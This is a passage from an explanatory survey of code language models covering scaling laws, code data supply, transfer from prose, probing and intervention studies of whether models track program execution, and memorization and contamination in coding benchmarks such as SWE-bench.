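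The Farseer law fits somewhat better, with an average error of 0.82% on the 117 runs compared with 1.03%. Its prediction for the model above was 0.2535, almost exactly the measured loss.

The two laws give very different limits for how low the loss could go as the model and the data grow without limit. The Chinchilla law includes a constant for this limit, which the fit set at 0.2193. The Farseer law has no separate constant, and its loss approaches exp(−14.0414), or about 0.0000008. The measured losses are too far above either limit to show which is right, so the difference comes from the shape of the formulas.

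Luo and colleagues give a reason to expect a limit near zero. In any finite collection of code, a particular run of 4,095 tokens will almost never occur twice, so only one token ever follows it and there is no uncertainty about which. This reasoning holds for the training files, which a large enough model could memorize, but not for new code, where a programmer may have called a variable `total` or `s` and no amount of earlier code could determine which. On unseen code, some floor above zero seems unavoidable, whether or not it is 0.2193.

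### How much code a model needs, and how much there is

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. The usual ratio for prose is about 20 tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues trained three models with the same large compute budget but different ratios.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens of code | Measured loss |
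|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The Farseer law predicted a best ratio of about 150, and the model trained at that ratio had the lowest loss, although it was about a third of the size of the one trained at the ratio for prose. But the differences in loss are small, and there was only one run at each of three ratios, so the true optimum could be some distance from 150.

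Luo and colleagues attribute this need for data to repetition in code. Programmers often reuse the same patterns, so a model learns the common ones early and then has to train on a vast amount of code to encounter new ones. They suggest that choosing more complex code would help more than simply adding more of it.

The largest open collection of code is *The Stack v3*, released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face finished crawling 224 million GitHub repositories in August 2025, then removed near-duplicates and low-quality files, which left a training set of about 4.9 trillion tokens. At 150 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 33 billion parameters. But the best ratio rises with the training budget, and extending the fitted Chinchilla law to 4.9 trillion tokens gives a model of only about 10 billion parameters. A larger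 model trained on the same code should still reach a lower loss, but its developers would get less for their money than if they had more code.

The Stack's training set of public code grew from about 200 billion tokens in the first version to about 550 billion in the second, and the third is nearly nine times the size of the second. Most of that last increase came from keeping a larger share of the files, since the unfiltered collection grew only from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a bug had made the second version discard more than its developers intended. Another ninefold increase is therefore unlikely soon, except perhaps through code that models write.

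Stricter selection leaves much less code. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, filtered out poor files, and kept about 187 billion tokens. At 150 tokens per parameter, that would suit a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

Material that connects code with its purpose is scarcer still. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a dataset of 10 million pull requests totaling 68.6 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the size of The Stack v3's training set. The Stack v3, the largest supply of code, has no issues, pull requests or revision history, and its training set omits the saved outputs of notebooks. It does contain tests and comments, but it lacks much of what the optimists' argument relies on.

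Developers also make up for the shortage with synthetic code written by models. Hui, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024) had an earlier model generate code and kept only the code that ran. This increases the supply, but the filter adds information from execution that the repositories did not contain.

### Borrowing from other programming languages

A developer who is short of code in one language can add code in another. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, which shares its main title with a different paper. They trained one model on two passes over 64 billion tokens in one language, and another on one pass over the same tokens plus 64 billion tokens in a second language. They then compared the two models' losses on the first language.

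Adding a second language usually helped more than repeating the data from the first. The loss on Java was 0.903 after two passes through the Java data and 0.718 when C#, a language with similar syntax, replaced the second pass. Every added language lowered the loss on Java, while the gains for the five other languages that benefited were all below 6%, so the Java model trained on repeated data may have been unusually poor. Python was the exception, because adding Java lowered its loss by 0.010 but adding any of the other five languages raised it by between 0.007 and 0.021.

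Some of this transfer could come from shared keywords and similar libraries, but that is a harder way to explain a translation experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained models on documents that placed a Python program next to its equivalent in another language. These models also translated better between languages they had never seen paired, such as Java and Go, than models trained on the same programs in shuffled order. They seem to have learned something about what the programs had in common. But the researchers had to assemble 900 billion tokens of equivalent programs, and ordinary repositories rarely include translations.

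### Does a code model need prose?

Nearly every well-known code model was also trained on a lot of ordinary English. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a training set of 10.6 trillion tokens that combines code with web pages and mathematics. Prose is easier to find than good code, and training on it may give a model knowledge about the world that code leaves out.

Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% prose, and again with 30% code and 70% prose. They compared models trained on the same amount of code, so the prose in the mixtures was additional training data. For a model with 0.94 billion parameters, training on code alone gave the lowest loss at every ratio of data to parameters, which means the added prose made the model worse at predicting code.

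Prose did help small models when code was scarce, but the evidence for this is weaker. The benefit was clearest at 31.6 million parameters. The smallest model the team trained had 200 million, so this result is extrapolated from the fitted curves.

An earlier study from OpenAI found a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained some models only on Python from GitHub, and others on English text first and then on Python. They asked how much additional Python a model without the English would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, the answer followed the formula

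D_T = 1.9 × 10⁴ · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python the model did get, in characters. For a model with 100 million parameters and 10 million characters of Python, D_T is about 380 million, so reading English first was worth 38 times as much Python as the model had. Making a model ten times larger raised D_T about as much as giving it a hundred times more Python.

The formula held only while the model had less than about a tenth of the Python it could use. With plenty of Python, small models trained first on English ended up worse than those that were not, even after training on far more Python than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest that the early training on English leaves a network less able to absorb new material. They had not tuned the training for this situation, and they caution that large models might behave differently.

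*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) expresses the limit of such borrowing in a formula. If p is the amount of pretraining data and f the amount of data for the target task, then

L = (A·p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

If G, the "transfer gap", is above zero, even infinite pretraining leaves some loss that only data for the target task can remove. For a code model, that would mean no amount of English text could fully replace code.

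So far the evidence favors pure code wherever there is enough of it. The result was less clear when Li and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, measured solved problems instead of loss. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on different data, then fine-tuned them all on contest problems. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved with up to ten submissions, chosen from 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 programs it generated.

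| Programs to choose from | All GitHub code | Mostly prose, with some GitHub code | Only Python from GitHub | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 16.1% | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

Training on GitHub code in all languages worked best, but with 100,000 programs its lead over training on prose almost disappeared. Training on prose also worked much better than training on Python code alone, though that comparison is not quite fair because the Python model learned from and wrote only Python solutions.

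Hui and colleagues compared three mixtures of training data for a model with 7 billion parameters and reported that 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics did best. Their figures support this only for the average over all subjects.

| Share of code | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 31.3 |
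| 85% | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| 70% | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 |

The model trained on pure code scored highest on both coding measures. It led the 70% mixture by at most two points, and since the 85% mixture scored lower than either, much of the variation may be chance. Hui and colleagues also say their series builds on existing Qwen2.5 models, so even the "pure code" model may have been trained on plenty of prose beforehand.

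The kind of prose probably matters too. The same team collected web pages about programming, such as documentation and tutorials, and filtered them in four stages. A smaller model's coding scores rose from 41.6% to 46.8% as the filtering improved. Luo and colleagues instead added general text, and a model can learn less about Python from a novel or a news story than from a tutorial.

These studies can reach different conclusions and all be right, because they measure different abilities. Luo's team and OpenAI's measured loss on code. In a typical source file, English appears mainly in names and comments, so a model can predict the file well without being able to follow a request. Contest problems have long English statements, and a model that misreads one will write the wrong program even if it knows Python well. That may be why training on prose worked nearly as well as training on GitHub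 code in AlphaCode's experiment.

Everyday requests can also require knowledge of how people live and work. If the shop owner asks for "average daily sales, but remember we're closed on Sundays", the programmer has to realize that Sundays should not count as days with zero sales. Such knowledge is common in ordinary prose, and a model's loss on production code would hardly change if the model lacked it. GitHub also contains plenty of English, though, and StarCoderBase learned to turn short descriptions into programs from GitHub data alone. Repositories may therefore be enough for writing code from brief, precise descriptions, but the case for adding prose is stronger when a request depends on everyday knowledge.

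### What a lower loss shows

In Luo's experiments, the loss decreased on private code that the models had never seen. Memorized files cannot explain this, so the models must have learned patterns that also hold in other people's projects. Those patterns may be rules about what programs do or habits of naming and layout.

Comparisons between programming languages show how much the loss depends on the text itself. Yang and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law for each of seven languages and found that C# had the lowest loss floor and Python the highest. They attribute the difference to C#'s strict rules and consistent naming, which leave a programmer fewer ways to write the same thing, and do not conclude that models understand C# best. Luo and colleagues found lower losses on code than on prose, but this is not evidence that models understand programs better than English.

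A model can also learn a great deal about execution while its loss barely changes. This happened in Meta's experiment with execution traces, where someone looking only at the loss on programmers' fixes would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing from the traces.

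## Do models trained on program text come to track what programs do?

Researchers can learn little about execution from the loss, so several have looked inside the models instead. A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a program. If the model tracks what the program does, its activations should contain some record of it.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

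Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of the variable `t` in functions like `total`, which adds up a list. The researcher has the model process thousands of such programs, saves its activations at a chosen point in each, and runs the programs to find the real value of `t` there. A probe then learns to predict the value from the activations, and the researcher tests it on programs left out of its training. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible value:

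s = Wh + b

Here h is the vector of activations. Training the probe adjusts the numbers W and b but doesn't change the model. The probe's answer is the value with the highest score.

The main weakness of this method is that the probe may learn to compute the answer itself. If a program sets `t` to 2 and then adds 4 to it, the activations might record only the text of those two lines. A large enough probe could learn to do the addition, and the researcher would wrongly credit the model with tracking `t`.

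One precaution is to keep probes small. Another, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. This detects a probe that can fit anything, but not one that has learned the rules of the programming language. Random labels follow no rules, so such a probe would fail on them, just as a probe that only reads out what the model already represents would.

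### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024) designed an experiment around this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. The robot can move forward one square, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. This version has no variables, loops or conditions, so each instruction leads to exactly one new state.

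The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids and their finishing grids, followed by the program, but none of the states in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter network from scratch on these texts, using only next-token prediction.

As a test, the model wrote a program for each of 10,000 new sets of grids. A program was correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right finishing grids. During the first half of training, about 10% of the programs were correct, and at one point the model wrote nine `pickMarker` instructions regardless of the grids. Over the next quarter, its programs became more varied and the share of correct ones rose to 25%. In the last quarter, it rose to 92.4%.

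Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict three facts from the model's activations as it generated each instruction: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. By the end of the model's training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%.

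In the second half of training, these scores rose almost in step with the share of correct programs. In a linear regression, the linear probe's scores explained 90% of the variation in that share. However, this result comes from roughly ten snapshots of a single training run, and any two abilities that improve with training will be correlated.

Recalling final grids from the training texts would not explain the probes' success, because every training program had at least six instructions and the texts never included the result of running a shorter one. The largest probe still read the robot's direction correctly 89.1% of the time after one instruction and 87.1% after five. Recall may have helped a little, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six.

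### Giving the instructions new meanings

It was still possible that the activations held only a list of the instructions so far, and that the probes had learned to follow them. Jin and Rinard tested this as follows:

1. They kept the trained model, the programs it had written and the saved activations.
2. They gave the instructions new meanings and reran the programs from the same starting grids, which produced new positions and directions for the robot.
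3. They trained a new probe to predict these new states from the old activations.
4. They compared its score with that of the original probe.

If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the instructions' new meanings as easily as the real ones. If they held the robot's real state, a probe for the new meanings would have to convert that state into where the robot would be under different rules, and should do worse. The experiment used two sets of new meanings.

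| Instruction | Flipped meaning | Scrambled meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Turn left | Move |
| Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Move | Move | Turn left |
| Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |

The new probes did worse in every case.

| Probe | Real meanings | Flipped | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
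| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model had learned to represent the real meanings. They are probably right, but neither comparison is conclusive. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under the scrambled meanings, compared with two under the real ones. This makes the robot's direction harder to work out from a list of instructions, so a probe that worked it out itself, instead of reading it from the model, might also have scored lower.

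Flipping left and right does not make the robot's route harder to work out, but the finishing grids in the prompt contain information about the real route and help less with the flipped one. When the researchers blanked out those grids and fed the model ready-made programs, the difference almost disappeared. For the state one instruction back, where the probes did best, the linear probe scored 60.5% on the real meanings and 59.8% on the flipped ones, and the largest probe scored 82.5% and 82.4%. One would also expect a small difference if the model did track the robot, because a mirror image is easy to compute from the original. Scores on the scrambled meanings stayed lower, at 51.5% for the linear probe and 77.7% for the largest.

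Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment gave the learner no inputs or outputs, but every program in this experiment came with five examples of each, so the result does not overturn theirs. This experiment bears more directly on their dispute with Michael over unit tests, because the model learned from the examples even though nobody had equipped it to recognize them.

However, a language with five instructions is much simpler than Python, and few functions on GitHub come with five correct worked examples. Jin and Rinard also did not test whether altering the model's record of the robot would change the program it wrote, so their results do not establish that the model used this record.

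### What code models pick up from repositories

For real code, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, found a test that needs no probe. They took Java functions with two branches and swapped the branches, which preserves the behavior only if the comparison changes too:

```java
if (a == b) { return true; } else { return false; }
if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
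```

They blanked out the comparison in each version and had a model fill it in. A model that relied on the most common choice, or gave the original's answer both times, would get at most one of the two right. They used 1,425 functions to test CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which learn mainly by filling in missing tokens in code, and RoBERTa, a similar model of English.

| Model | Original correct | Swapped correct | Both correct |
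|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 48.1% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
| CodeBERT | 84.6% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% |

GraphCodeBERT's training also included information about how values pass between variables, so CodeBERT is the better test of learning from text alone. The models did even better when the two sides of a comparison were swapped, so that `low <= high` became `high >= low`. CodeBERT got both versions right 86.8% of the time.

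The models could have memorized some of these comparisons, but probably not most. For 55% of the functions, neither version of the comparison appeared in the training data, and GraphCodeBERT still got both right in 53.1% of those cases.

When the branches of a conditional are swapped, a `<` in its condition must become `>=` to preserve the program's behavior, but the models often chose `>`. The two operators differ only when both sides are equal, so the models had the direction right but missed the boundary. Some correct answers may have come from convention, since code that creates a missing object usually follows a check for `null`, and a model can learn this pattern without following any values through the program.

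Probing studies have found a similar mixture. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, examined seven models, including CodeBERT and, in a later version of the study, StarCoder and Code Llama. They tested whether probes could recover a program's grammatical structure from the activations, and three facts closer to its behavior:

- which statements use a value that another statement set (data dependency)
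- which statements run only if some condition holds (control dependency)
- which statement can run after which (control flow)

The probes recovered grammar well, behavior less well, and control flow least well. The large language models had no great advantage over much smaller ones. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) summarizes an earlier study by Troshin and Chirkova, which found that code models captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing. However, a model may hold information in a form that a simple probe misses, as happened in the logic experiment described earlier.

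Types are a simpler aspect of behavior. A value's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a whole number or a list, and it determines which operations work on it. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) probed Code Llama and a smaller model, SantaCoder, on generated programs that call one of two functions. One function might return `x + 1` and the other `len(xs)`. If the program passes the number 30328, only the first will work.

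The researchers tested how well probes could identify one of eight types, then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random labels, which left a maximum of 87.5 points. On Python code without type annotations, the probes scored 84 points for Code Llama and 85 for SantaCoder. The same probes also worked on Java, though less well, scoring 47 points for Code Llama and 73 for SantaCoder. This suggests that the models represent types in partly the same way in both languages.

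The probes did poorly at choosing the right function in unlabeled Python, scoring 12 and 4 points out of a possible 50, compared with 47 and 43 when labels stated the types. The activations therefore contained the number's type but little that a linear probe could use to tell which function would accept it. When the researchers gave variables names that suggested the wrong type, the scores for the number's type fell to 61 and 76.

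Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 sessions in which agents worked on issues from real repositories, and trained linear probes to predict from the models' activations whether the current code would pass its tests. For the stronger of two models, the probe reached an AUC of up to 0.83, which means it scored a passing version higher than a failing one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes could also predict, better than chance, whether the code would pass about 25 steps later.

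This result has simpler explanations than foresight. An agent runs tests as it works, so the activations may just record results the model has already received. They may also reflect how hard the task is. On one benchmark the probe was still above chance 50 steps ahead, at about 0.60, which is consistent with the activations reflecting that some tasks are more likely to succeed. Both models had also gone through much more training than next-token prediction on repositories.

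### Changing the activations and watching the output

Even a perfect probe shows only that a fact is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. An intervention tests this by changing only the relevant part of the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, and an equally large random change has no such effect, the model's answer depends on that part.

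Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, show that a model's activations can contain an answer that the model can't use. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answers were single digits. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to test whether the answer could be read from the activations. To test whether the model could use it, they copied the activations into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and checked whether the remaining layers produced the right answer.

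On average, the probe could read the answer 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of more than a third of the network's depth. For some programs, the model never became able to use the answer. It reached a usable answer and kept it in 61.1% of programs with a single function call, but in 2.5% of those where functions called one another three deep, though the probe could read the answer about as early in both cases.

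For programs where the model had never reached a usable answer, the team then copied the activations from the layer where the probe first succeeded into the last few layers. This produced the right answer in 22% to 38% of cases, depending on the type of program. In those cases, the model had evidently computed something useful but not used it in its answer. The programs were very short, however, and Qwen2.5-Coder's skill does not come from repository text alone.

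A smaller experiment traced a complete mechanism for following variable assignments. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 37.8-million-parameter network on 450,000 programs made of assignments such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`. To give the value of a variable at the end of a program, the model had to follow up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. It guessed at first, then learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy passed 99.9%.

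To check how the model did this, the researchers found one small part of its activations that seemed to hold numbers and another that seemed to hold variable names. They replaced each with the corresponding part of the model's activations on a slightly different program. The model's answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. Training on next-token prediction had therefore produced something that works like a computer's memory, at least for a very simple language.

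However, interventions showed that the model still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, taking it directly from there. Checking only the model's answers would not have revealed this, because its accuracy was nearly perfect.

When a model writes ordinary code, changing its activations can have a clear effect that is hard to explain. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of correctness in Gemma-2-2b, a general language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. They found a feature that was active more often before the model wrote a correct program than before it wrote a wrong one. Strengthening this feature fixed 4.04% of the wrong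 programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones.

Removing the feature had a larger effect. It broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. But without the feature, the model tended to write comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be needed to produce any code, whether or not it is correct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of the method and warn that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how well it works.

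The most relevant intervention for learning from public code is on StarCoderBase, because its training data came from GitHub. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, took real Python and TypeScript files in which the model could correctly fill in a missing type label. They renamed variables and types or deleted other labels, none of which changes what the program does, until the model got the label wrong. For each layer they then computed a steering vector,

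v = average of (h_original − h_edited)

where h_original and h_edited are the activations for the two versions of a file. They added v to the activations for new files on which similar edits had misled the model.

After edits that renamed types in Python, the vectors corrected 90% of the 1-billion-parameter model's mistakes, compared with 10% for random vectors. Vectors from TypeScript files corrected 85% of the same Python mistakes. The correct type varied from file to file, so one fixed vector could not have supplied it. The model must already have had most of the information it needed to predict the type, in a form shared by both languages, and the edits had kept the model from using that information.

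The method was much less effective when the researchers had renamed only variables. It corrected 24% of the mistakes in Python, compared with 17% for random vectors. The model may depend on variable names for a good part of what it gets right about types, and renaming a variable removes that information from the text.

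## Do models recall code they have seen or work out new code?

A model that writes a correct `mean` has given only weak evidence that it can work out new code, because public code is full of averaging functions and it may be remembering one. Most programming tests raise the same doubt. Their designers tend to take problems from the web, which models also learn from, so the answers may be in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. It can affect even a problem written from scratch, since people start posting solutions as soon as the problem is public.

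A model can produce a correct program in four ways. It can copy code word for word, or recall a known solution and write it out with different names and layout. It can combine known techniques in a program that nobody has written before, as professional programmers do much of the time. It can also solve a problem that had no known solution. A good search engine could do the copying and much of the recall, so showing that a model understands programming requires evidence that it can also combine techniques or find new ones.

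### Copying word for word

In 2021, a GitHub engineer measured how often Copilot reproduced its training code. The sample was 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees during an internal trial. Software picked out the suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words", or about six average lines, with the training code. Each bracket or punctuation mark counted as a word.

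That left 473 suggestions, or 185 without near-repeats. The engineer then set aside 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the one obvious way to do something. The other 41 were recitations, about one for every ten weeks an employee used Copilot with Python. All 41 passages appeared in at least 10 training files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. Copilot mostly recited near the top of a file, where it had little context. It once suggested starting an empty file with a software license that appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

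Copilot therefore seldom copied long passages, but the method could detect little other copying. Changing a single variable name interrupts a run of matching words, so the filter would have missed many memorized solutions with renamed variables. It would also have missed short functions such as the two-line `mean`.

### Remembering a solution

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, also looked for copies with the names changed. They compared the benchmarks' own solutions character by character with passages in two collections of training data, and kept the 500 closest passages for each problem. They then ran a plagiarism detector that ignores names and compares the programs' grammatical structure. They counted a solution as seen if either method found a perfect match.

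The Python code used to train StarCoderBase contained 18.9% of the solutions to HumanEval and 20.8% of those to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, despite a filter meant to remove both benchmarks. StarCoderBase solved 30.5% of all HumanEval problems but 22.6% of those whose solutions were not in its training data, which implies that it solved about 64% of those whose solutions were.

A match does not always mean that the benchmark leaked. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The usual answer compares the list's length with its length after removing duplicates:

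```python
len(data) == len(set(data))
```

The match in the training data was a function called `is_simple(graph)`, which uses the same comparison for another purpose. A student who learned the trick there and used it in the exercise would not be cheating. Exercises with common solutions are probably also easier, which would explain part of the gap between 64% and 22.6%.

The lower figure is useful for the narrow question because StarCoderBase learned almost entirely from GitHub. It solved more than a fifth of the problems that had no exact match in its training data. When Riddell and colleagues also removed problems with a close match, its score fell to between 15% and 20%, depending on how close a match they allowed.

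Most developers keep their training data secret, which rules out a search of this kind. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues used dates instead. The training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo ended in September 2021, apart from small exceptions, so later problems should have been new to these models. They collected contest problems from Codeforces and puzzles from Project Euler, a site of mathematical questions usually answered by writing a program. Both sites had published problems for years before and after the cutoff. They also counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem.

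Among problems published before its training cutoff in September 2021, GPT-4 did better on those mentioned more often on GitHub. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a Codeforces test and 47.8% higher odds of solving a Project Euler puzzle. The association disappeared for problems published after the cutoff. If popular problems were just easier, the association should have continued. The problems' difficulty and topics also did not change significantly in a way that could explain the result.

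None of the models solved any of the 73 Project Euler puzzles published after the cutoff, but they had to state the answer without running a program, and many of the puzzles are hopeless under that restriction unless one remembers the answer. On Codeforces, where the models did write programs, they had more trouble with harder problems, whether those were published before or after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that memory did not explain all of the models' performance.

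### SWE-bench and its replacement

These models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same problem. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python projects, and the programmers' fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. GPT-5 had the real fixes and 15 turns per task to find a prompt that made the tested model reproduce what it had memorized. For the strongest examples, another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given too much away.

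All three models could reproduce the programmer's fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix to Django, a framework for building websites, and gave the correct line numbers. The fix changed the end of a pattern that usernames must match.

Models can also recall code in less obvious ways. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` option that the task description never explicitly asked for. GPT-5.2 recalled, as an experienced Django user might today, that Django introduced the option around version 4.1, and inferred that the tests would check for it. The task was supposed to measure whether a model could work out a fix from the issue and the old code, but these didn't contain enough information to pass the tests.

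OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. A model that remembers the real fix has a large advantage when the tests check for something the description leaves out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how widespread recall was. They revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that could not see the repository, and had experts judge whether the model mentioned details it had not been given. Every model mentioned such details for more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model named only the right file or function, which someone who knew the project well might guess. For more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled part of the actual fix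 or its tests.

The team also tested how much familiarity helped GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Disguising the repositories without changing what the code did lowered pass@1 by 6.0 to 14.4 points, but not on tasks newer than the models. Familiarity evidently accounts for some of the benchmark scores, but most of these models are small, cheap versions, and the strongest ones may depend on familiarity to a different degree.

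Questions about repositories have the same weakness. According to *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), models often answered them by recalling Stack Overflow, and some responses repeated the accepted answer almost word for word. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers told the models to ignore what they already knew, though this instruction may also have discouraged them from using general knowledge of programming. A response can also resemble the accepted answer without being recalled from it. One of the paper's examples is advice to replace Java's `int` with `Integer`, which many Java programmers would give without looking anything up.

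OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and less contamination, as a replacement. No model could recite a complete fix from it. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Others require behavior that the description omits or contradicts, so a model could pass them only by making a lucky guess, following the project's conventions, or remembering the fix. The rise in scores is too large for broken tasks to explain, but the final score doesn't reliably measure how often the models can work out a fix for themselves.

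### Languages with little public code

Another way to limit recall is to choose a programming language that few people use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 on esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. The 80 problems ranged from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and each prompt contained the language's full documentation. The best models solved every problem in Python.

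| Language | How programs work | Repositories with its tag on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a long tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | The computer moves around a grid of characters | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Everything is a function applied to another function | 25 | 1.2% |
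| Shakespeare | The program is the script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points. Models did best when they could see the interpreter's output and revise their programs, but even then GPT-5.4 solved only nine problems in Befunge-98.

The models could not transfer their Python skills to these languages by reading a manual, but a shortage of examples may not have been the main reason. Brainfuck has over twenty times as many repositories as Befunge-98, yet the models did worse in Brainfuck. These languages are also difficult by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Adding two numbers in Brainfuck takes a loop that subtracts 1 from the first and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches zero. An experienced Python programmer with the same manual would probably struggle too.

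A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), reports more favorable results for newer systems. It returned to four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents adapted by metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce other programs. For example, an agent could write a Python function that outputs the Brainfuck loop for adding two numbers, then build larger programs from such pieces.

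This moves most of the work into a familiar language, but it takes more than recall. The agent still has to know what each Brainfuck command does, or the generated program will fail. It is applying a decades-old compiler technique to a language it has seen few examples of.

### Familiar techniques in new programs

Models can also struggle with unfamiliar code in a familiar language. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models kept misunderstanding nanochat, his compact Python project for training a chatbot.

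Training on eight chips at once requires combining their results after each step. Most projects use a standard component of the PyTorch library for this, but Karpathy had written a custom routine instead. The models kept trying to bring the standard component back. They also added unnecessary error handling and used outdated functions. Karpathy said this was because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". The newcomer to the weather project made a similar mistake by treating a deliberate choice as an error.

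Karpathy found models useful for routine code and for rewriting a component in Rust, a language he knew less well. For the Rust rewrite, a working Python version and tests made mistakes easier to catch. This is one programmer's experience with the models of 2025, including GPT-5 Pro, and agents have improved a great deal since. But it shows how knowledge of common practice can hinder a model when a project departs from that practice.

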